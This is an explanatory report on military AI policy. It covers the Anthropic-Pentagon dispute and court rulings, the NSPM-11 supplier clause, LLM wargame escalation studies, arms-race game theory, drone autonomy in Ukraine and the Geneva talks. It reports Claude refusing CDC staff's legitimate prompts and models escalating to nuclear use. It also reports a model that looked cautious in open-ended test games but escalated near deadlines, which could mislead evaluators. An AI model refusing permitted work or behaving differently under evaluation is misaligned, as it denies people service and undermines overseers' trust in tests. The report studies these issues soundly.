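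The reported cause fits several explanations. An old database entry can mislead an officer with a paper file as well as a program. If Maven displayed the entry as a confirmed military site, the software passed on a human error and perhaps made it look more reliable. Software could also have prevented the strike, for instance by comparing the entry with recent satellite images and flagging a playground. Investigators could distinguish these cases if they had a record of who or what first nominated the target, who approved it, and when anyone last checked the building's use. The Senate committee's plan to make systems record how they select targets would help if it covered targeting software as well as weapons.

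Minab is therefore strong evidence that a modern targeting process can fail terribly with people in it, and weak evidence about AI.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security staff, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for these customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what staff asked the model or stop them from breaking the terms. Claude Gov's monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

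In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to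 reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. A formal determination followed on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, had also written the memo justifying the designation. On March 4, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

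### Reliability against control

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. According to the Congressional Research Service, Amodei said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. In a January email to the Pentagon, he based the restrictions on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On surveillance, Anthropic argued instead that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still be unacceptable.

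The reliability argument describes the technology well. A language model's errors are hard to foresee, and its developer has probably seen more of them than any customer. It is less clear that the developer should make the final decision about its use. The Pentagon could reply that its own tests and senior review are meant to keep unreliable weapons out of service, and that an unready model would fail them. But that reply depends on a test office that had just lost most of its staff and a review that the deputy secretary can waive. A contractual limit adds a barrier that doesn't depend on either.

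The Pentagon's main objection was that elected leaders and the officers under them, rather than a company that sells to the armed forces, should decide what those forces may lawfully do. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If that was accurate, the restrictions would have blocked nothing the Pentagon then planned, and the dispute was about who sets the limits. The Congressional Research Service likewise found no public indication that the military was using Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon.

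The department also had a practical worry that Anthropic might interfere at a bad moment. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to a restriction. This would be unworkable during a missile attack. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies. The offer of exceptions may have been an attempt to be flexible.

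Michael's other example was a question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and the court noted that Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop it. One question from an executive is weak evidence that Anthropic intended sabotage. Yet a commander who relies on a model for planning has good reason to want certainty that it will keep working. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on this ground, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

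Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits concerned the penalties that went beyond a change of supplier.

### Two courts and two designations

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on April 8 to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict".

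The final rulings came a month apart and went in opposite directions.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
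| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The exclusion followed from a refused contract term, not from advocacy |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

The judges also differed on how much technical control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found it undisputed that the company has no control over a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic can't patch the model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

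The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority read the 2018 law as making motive irrelevant, so it did not need to find bad intentions.

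Both technical descriptions can be true. A fixed version can't change to work against its users in the middle of a battle, but a customer who wants better versions every few months depends on how the supplier trains them. Testing each version before accepting it should catch a broad refusal to help with military work, although it could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. This applies to every company's models, so the majority's concern seems a better reason for testing thoroughly and using several suppliers than for excluding one supplier.

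In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers intentionally deceptive acts like sabotage and was not meant to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This risk is the ruling's most important consequence for restraint, because suppliers are less likely to insist on limits, including those based on real knowledge of their models' faults, if they expect to lose their government business and perhaps some of their other customers.

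On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, even though Anthropic won in California.

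The government has acted inconsistently. In April, Anthropic was discussing its newer Mythos model with senior White House officials, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to deploy it.

### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

President Trump's June memorandum extended the Pentagon's concern to every supplier. Under it, companies must not be able to disable or degrade military AI, prevent its use, or modify it without approval, and agencies may enforce this by contract "or other means". As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even if they are only subcontractors. Agency heads may allow exceptions of up to a year, for example for testing or urgent operations, and must report each exception within 30 days to two of the president's senior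 assistants.

The clause addresses a real danger with models that run on a supplier's own servers. The supplier could cut off access during a crisis, or an update meant for ordinary customers could change how the model answers a military planner.

The drawback is that a company can't withdraw the model on its own authority if it discovers a dangerous fault. It has to persuade officials, who may be in the middle of an operation and may understand the fault less well. The clause allows repairs that the government approves, so the drawback should be minor if officials respond quickly. On isolated classified networks, the company usually couldn't intervene anyway.

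It is less clear whether the clause covers refusals that come from training. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the commercial version of Claude, and it refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. Such a refusal prevents a use without anyone at the company intervening at the time. If the clause covers these refusals, suppliers have a reason to remove them, including some that might stop a disastrous request. If it doesn't, a company could move its limits from the contract, where the Pentagon can read them, into the model's training, where testers would have to find them.

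The clause may not prohibit restrictions like Anthropic's. A contractual promise does not give the company the technical ability to stop anything, and Lin found that Anthropic had no such ability. But officials would probably read the memorandum more strictly, since it fairly obviously came out of the dispute.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* assesses the memorandum in separate essays by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. He favours leaving that decision to Congress rather than to the company, the executive branch or the courts. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the memorandum as a whole, but asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology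 of a leading AI company. Legislation would answer the Pentagon's objection to a private veto while keeping a limit in place. But Congress changes laws slowly, and a rule based on the reliability of today's models might last long after the models improve.

### Language models in simulated crises

Anthropic has said that national security agencies use its models for operational planning, among other things. Researchers have tested language models in a related role by having them play national leaders in a crisis.

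An early experiment was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries. On every turn, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three starting situations, one with no initial conflict. All five models sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It would not be sensible to deploy that version as an adviser, and all five models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

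*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) added the comparison with people that this design lacked. In the study, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated the same teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but could be more aggressive, and the differences depended on the model and the instructions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. A planner who used such a model to predict how a particular leader would react could therefore be badly misled.

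Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in, though some reduced the level of violence.

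The 95% figure is alarming, but it doesn't estimate the chance of nuclear war with an AI adviser. Payne put the models in severe crises and gave them escalating options, including nuclear ones. There were no human players for comparison, and the 21 games were far from independent because the same three models played one another repeatedly. A model may also treat the exercise as fiction, in which using the weapon is the more interesting move. In a real government, advisers, officers and a head of state would stand between a model's recommendation and a launch.

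Users can also change how much a model escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused the design of an earlier wargame study and added two simple interventions that needed no technical skill, which substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their result is encouraging for careful users, but it also means that a careless instruction could make a model's advice more aggressive without any change to the model.

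Payne found a similar sensitivity to deadlines. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end and won none of them. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won 75% of the time. An evaluator who ran only the open-ended games would probably have approved it as a cautious adviser.

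## How war and rivalry loosen the limits, and what other states require

Like the language models in Payne's games, governments may take bigger risks when they think time is short. A state that fears that a rival will field autonomous weapons first has a reason to test its own less, even if it would prefer that both sides test fully. War adds more direct pressure, because troops die while engineers are still working. In Ukraine, this pressure has moved some control from operators to onboard software, though there is still little evidence of fully autonomous weapons in combat. Other states publish less about their limits than the United States does, and governments did not agree to start drafting international rules until November 2026.

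### Why two cautious rivals might both rush

Two hypothetical states, A and B, are developing similar weapons, and each can either test its weapon fully or rush it into service. A state that rushes loses 4 units on average to accidents. If only one state rushes, it gains 2 units from being first, and the other loses 6 because falling behind could mean losing a war. If both rush, neither is ahead, and each has only its accident losses. The first number in each cell is A's result, and the second is B's.

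| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 0, 0 | −6, −2 |
| **A rushes** | −2, −6 | −4, −4 |

Both states do best if both test. If A expects B to test, A should test too, because it would lose 2 by rushing alone. But if A expects B to rush, A should also rush, because it would then lose 4 instead of 6. Two states that would both prefer to test can therefore end up rushing because neither trusts the other to test. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt.

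With these numbers, A should test as long as it thinks the chance that B will rush is below one half. If c is the accident cost, g the gain from rushing alone and d the loss from waiting alone, the threshold is:

q = (c − g) / (d − g)

Raising the accident cost from 4 to 5 raises the threshold to three quarters, so A would keep testing despite much more suspicion. Raising the first-mover gain from 2 to 3 lowers it to one third. Larger changes make trust irrelevant:

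| Change | Accident cost | Gain from rushing alone | Loss from waiting alone | What each state should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 6 | Whatever it expects the other to do |
| Cheaper accidents | 1 | 2 | 6 | Rush |
| Larger first-mover gain | 4 | 5 | 6 | Rush |
| Costlier accidents | 7 | 2 | 6 | Test |
| Smaller loss from waiting | 4 | 2 | 3 | Test |

In the two cases where both sides should rush, they would still be better off if both tested. But each would gain by breaking a promise to test, so an agreement would need inspections or penalties. In the original game, a believable promise would be enough.

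When decision-makers choose whether to test or rush a weapon, they weigh only the accident losses they expect to bear themselves, so unreported civilian deaths may barely affect the decision. Harm to the rival doesn't affect it either. If each rushed weapon also did 3 units of damage to the other state, perhaps by starting an unwanted clash, two rushing states would lose 7 units each instead of 4. Yet neither would have any more reason to test, because testing its own weapon wouldn't prevent the damage from the other's.

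Real states can vary how thoroughly they test, and they can change course if they see a rival holding back. But this restraint is difficult to see with software, because states can use satellites to count missile silos but not the trials behind a recognition network.

### Danzig's warning and the reply

Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Clinton, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, that winning such a race would not make the United States safe. Complex, opaque and interacting technologies will produce accidents, unexpected effects and sabotage. Superiority may deter attacks, but it does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to states with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and thought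 nobody could reliably estimate by how much.

Danzig wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to design systems that can recover from failure. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their technology through agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. This follows from his premise that a rival's accident can hurt the United States, since American testing alone can't prevent such an accident.

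His view that keeping humans in the loop brings "little and declining benefit" seems too sweeping. It fits a ship under missile attack much better than a slow strike on a building.

The usual reply, essentially Horowitz's, is that unsafe weapons give no advantage because unreliable weapons don't work well. If a rushed weapon works only half as well, the gain from being first falls from 2 to 1 and the loss from waiting falls from 6 to 3. The loss from accidents, which is 4, now exceeds both, so each state should test its weapons regardless of what the other does.

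This reply works for weapons that fail often, but a weapon that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements keeps almost all of its military advantage, so states still have an incentive to rush. A state can learn from 100 trials whether such a weapon is useful, but needs thousands to rule out failures this rare. A state in a hurry will be most tempted to skip these extra trials, because it already knows the weapon works.

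Danzig has since urged the Pentagon to move faster. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says it doesn't need a wake-up call about AI but needs "to get out of bed". His later paper is about AI and cybersecurity, so he hasn't necessarily changed his mind about autonomous weapons. He could consistently want quick defences against AI-assisted hacking and slow approval of weapons that choose their own targets.

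### What jamming did in Ukraine

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that one small attack drone typically needs three to six people. Most drones there depend on a continuous radio link to a pilot, and they usually crash or drift off course if jamming or terrain cuts it. Both armies therefore had a strong reason to move some of the pilot's work onto the drone.

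Terminal guidance is a modest form of autonomy. The pilot selects a vehicle on the video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because the pilot selects the target. Other software recognises likely targets for the pilot or helps the drone navigate without satellite signals. CSIS describes both uses as already routine in Ukraine.

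Both armies also adopted drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't block. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. Its popularity suggests that jamming doesn't force an army to adopt autonomy. The armies probably chose the cable more for cost and technical ease than on principle, since it is much easier to make than software that can find a camouflaged truck.

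The evidence for fully autonomous attacks is weak. CSIS says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", which would let a drone plan its own route, find its own target and choose how to strike it. It says that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

A difference in definitions might explain this. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that picks its own target is autonomous even if a person planned its route. The V2U could therefore meet the American definition without meeting the stricter CSIS one. But the public account of its autonomy rests on Ukrainian intelligence. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a powerful computer, but it is weaker evidence of whether the drone chose its own target on a particular flight. Mission software, flight logs or attacks observed after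 a confirmed loss of contact would be better evidence.

Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that campaigners told reporters in November 2026 that the armies in Ukraine and Gaza had already tested or used "killer robots". As of August, neither the United Nations nor the Red Cross had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Two months earlier, the Red Cross had described such weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The Red Cross defines them broadly enough to include old weapons like the Harpy, so its statement does not depend on anyone having verified a new kind of attack in Ukraine.

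Ukraine is good evidence that war loosens limits on autonomy, but weaker evidence for the racing argument, because an army whose radio links keep failing would want onboard targeting even if its enemy had none. Command software is a clearer case of rivalry. Russian military theorists envied Delta, the Ukrainian system that combines sensor feeds and drone positions on one map, and CSIS reports that Russia urgently began building an equivalent called Svod. This also fits Danzig's expectation that technology spreads quickly.

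### The American push for speed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a military AI strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told senior leaders that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth didn't define alignment, but it normally means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he meant that, he was prepared to accept less predictable systems to get them sooner.

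In terms of the payoff table, Hegseth assumed that the loss from waiting is greater than the loss from accidents. That may well be true of a program that predicts when aircraft need repairs, but it is much less obvious for a weapon that picks its own targets. He gave no estimate of either risk. The strategy covers both kinds of system. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

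Some of the strategy's instructions affect safety checks. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Most of Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than statute, so the board might be able to waive it, but the directive gives the power to waive senior review to the deputy secretary. Hegseth did not explain how the board's waiver power relates to the deputy secretary's. The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

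The strategy also calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. A test range running 50 trials a day could complete 1,500 in that time. Even if none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. Evaluators can ask a language model many more written questions than that, so the deadline matters most for uses that need live trials.

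Hegseth also ordered continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators within days. These could expose faults sooner than a long test programme that ends in a single report, if somebody records the failures and has the authority to stop the project. Under the same memo, officials rank projects by speed and impact, which gives project leaders little reason to report bad news.

The Pentagon's large drone programmes are mainly a way to buy more drones faster. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) described Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Replicator did not change the senior review, but it was expected to force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. A spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing a fully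 autonomous weapon.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much. The request weakens Scharre's argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was nowhere near large enough to count as an arms race. It doesn't refute the argument, because it covers far more than AI and is not an appropriation. Spending is also an incomplete measure of racing, because a state can race by shortening its tests without spending more.

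On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not fully exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to nominate a commander by January 7 and reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027. The project's leaders also want Congress to let the command buy equipment and act somewhat like a military service. If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

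Putting buyers and users in one command could help with unpredictable weapons, because soldiers who see a drone behave strangely could tell the people who pay for its software. But it could also leave one commander responsible for wanting the weapon, buying it and judging whether it is ready. None of the milestones Vincent describes concerns testing. The Pentagon's independent test office has been much reduced, so it matters who will check the new command's tests.

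The counter-drone guidance from the autumn of 2026 changes reviewers' incentives more than the rules they apply. The September memo required officials to treat delays as operational risks. In the corrected copy of November 5, Vincent reports, Hegseth told them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. Rejecting an unsafe gun therefore creates a record that superiors can question, but approving it creates no matching record of risk. Officials will probably approve more weapons, including some they should reject.

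Other parts of the guidance seem harmless or useful. According to Vincent, the task force will keep common hazard assessments and approved safety measures in one place, so that the services can learn from each other's reviews. The corrected memo also removed a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular deputy general counsel. This is probably less serious than it looks, since the changes, according to a footnote, remove references to that lawyer's post, and completed legal reviews still go to the General Counsel.

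| Step | What it changes | Effect on safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier Removal Board | Officials can waive requirements not set by statute | Can remove a check |
| 30-day target for new AI models | Troops get models sooner | Limits the time for testing |
| Replicator and its successor | The Pentagon buys more drones | No direct change |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | One organisation buys and uses drones | Depends on who runs and reviews its tests |
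| Faster authorisation of counter-drone software | Approval of tested systems takes days or weeks instead of months | Shortens a security check, which says little about targeting |
| "Risk of inaction" records | Superiors see each delay or denial | No formal change, but more pressure to approve |

### What other states require

The United Kingdom's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers military AI generally, throughout a system's life, including software that only gives advice. It would cover the hypothetical headquarters server that recommends trucks as targets, which Directive 3000.09 does not. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess and manage the risks of AI, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. But JSP 936 has no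 equivalent of the American senior review.

Since 2022, British policy has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase about appropriate human judgment, the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under its very narrow definition, such a weapon must be lethal, operate without any human involvement, be impossible to stop, attack indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A truck-hunting drone with a fixed program and a self-destruct timer would not meet this definition, so China could support the ban and still use the drone.

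Chinese officers and defence researchers have been more cautious than talk of an AI race suggests. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of their Chinese-language articles and found repeated concerns about unreliable and opaque AI, poor data and inadequate testing. The articles are several years old, and some authors may have stressed problems to win research funding. Still, they give American officials some reason to lower their estimate of how likely China is to rush, which can be enough to make testing the better choice in the payoff table.

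Israel does not appear to have published a detailed policy comparable to Directive 3000.09, and most of the public evidence about its practice comes from journalists. In April 2024 the magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even by the officers' account, Lavender was decision-support software, so a policy identical to the American directive would not have required senior officials to review it.

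Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that international talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). As far as outsiders can tell, Russia has published no approval procedure as detailed as the American one. CSIS describes Russia's V2U work as free of Western ethical and regulatory limits. That may be right, but Russian commanders may have secret rules.

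Treaty membership is a poor guide to how careful a state is. Britain, China and Russia all belong to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires members to determine whether new weapons would be lawful. The United States and Israel do not belong, but the US military reviews weapons as a matter of policy. The treaty does not require states to publish these reviews, so a rival can't use them to check whether a state tested a weapon properly.

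### The Red Cross proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended new binding rules to all states in May 2021, according to *Autonomous weapons*. The rules would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. They would restrict all others by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, scale and situations of use.

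Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that this proposal counts a weapon as unpredictable if its operator can't predict the outcome of using force, either because of the weapon's design or because of how the operator uses it. Since the definition covers use as well as design, the same munition could be lawful over an empty valley and prohibited over a town.

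The main difficulty is deciding how much unpredictability is too much. In a position paper, ICRC (2026) says that the user of an autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. If so, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some extent. The proposal makes sense only if "too unpredictable" means that the user can't foresee the limits of the weapon's effects. A commander who sends a munition to hunt radars in an uninhabited valley has good reason to believe that it won't hit a bus, even though she doesn't know which radar it will hit.

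The *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by a group of government experts in Geneva, would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should also limit the number of engagements, prevent the system from significantly changing its mission by itself, including through real-time machine learning, and ensure that it can be switched off in time or will disable itself.

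The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would go further than this draft, which bans certain uses but whose reference to existing law lets a government argue that nothing has changed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to keep the rule on effects and a later draft's requirements for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems. It also proposed prohibiting the development and use of weapons triggered by the presence of people, and allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it could be carrying only civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

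These additions would probably do more than the ban on unpredictability, because they are easier to apply. A reviewer can check whether a target list includes people by reading it, but needs test data, an agreed threshold and a forecast of the conditions in which commanders will use a learned system to decide whether it is predictable enough. The proposal doesn't give a numerical threshold, and a single number is unlikely to suit both a ship's gun and a munition used over a city.

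The additions have a military drawback, though. A weapon limited to targeting tanks and warships couldn't attack a commandeered civilian truck carrying ammunition, so an enemy would have a reason to use more civilian trucks.

The ban on blinding laser weapons, the ICRC's favourite precedent, shows that states can ban a weapon before it comes into wide use. But armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, whereas onboard targeting lets a drone keep working when jamming cuts its link to its operator. The more military advantage a ban would take away, the more states will want proof that their rivals are complying.

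### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva from November 16. Jurist reports that a campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the CCW works by consensus, so in practice every member has a veto.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

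Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. on the last night, November 21, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included the phrase on prohibitions and restrictions.

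States then adopted the weaker text. Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate. This division resembles the two tiers of the Red Cross proposal, but the mandate doesn't guarantee either tier.

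Løvold calls the result a "non-committal process". That seems fair, though it is a little more than another round of discussion, because the experts have a deadline and years of draft wording to start from. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes even the diluted expert report from September as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

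A non-binding instrument could still reduce racing between states that would prefer to test their systems if their rivals did too, but it would have to give them some evidence of each other's behaviour. The 2025 draft encourages states to exchange legal-review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Such exchanges are unlikely to reassure a suspicious rival. The accident-reporting systems that Danzig suggested would help more, although states would have to reveal some of their failures.

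Supporters of a binding treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, so that Russia and the United States could not veto it. States did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, so a similar agreement on autonomous weapons might not bind the states most likely to race one another. It could still discourage exports and make some members' weapons safer. But members can leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to withdraw from the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

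## What accidents show about whether the controls work

Accidents are better evidence of which controls have failed than of how much risk the controls remove. In the two best-documented American cases, a Navy cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988 and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Both happened before the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, so they can help assess testing, training, supervision and rules of use, but not the senior review that the directive introduced.

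### What would count as evidence

Suppose an official claims that the controls on a class of weapon halve the number of unintended engagements. To check this, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous faults testers and reviewers caught before fielding, and how often weapons that had passed every check still attacked the wrong target. The outsider would also need figures for similar weapons under weaker controls, because a low accident rate might only mean that the weapons were used for easy tasks.

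Faults caught before fielding, such as those behind the drone-boat collisions off California, show that trials can work. But the number of faults caught is hard to interpret, since a low number could mean either that the weapons are well built or that the testing is poor.

Comparisons with states that have weaker controls are even harder. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. This is hard to compare with the record of a state with stricter rules, because outsiders don't know how many airliners Iranian crews had tracked without firing, and because the crew expected an American attack that night.

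A small number of known accidents is weak evidence of safety when armed forces use a weapon rarely and keep reports secret. Suppose an army uses a weapon 300 times and the public hears of no wrong attacks. If every wrong attack became public, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong attacks would be about 1%. If only one in five became public, the bound would be about 5%, because 3 / (300 × 0.2) = 0.05. If outsiders don't know how often the army used the weapon, they can't calculate a bound.

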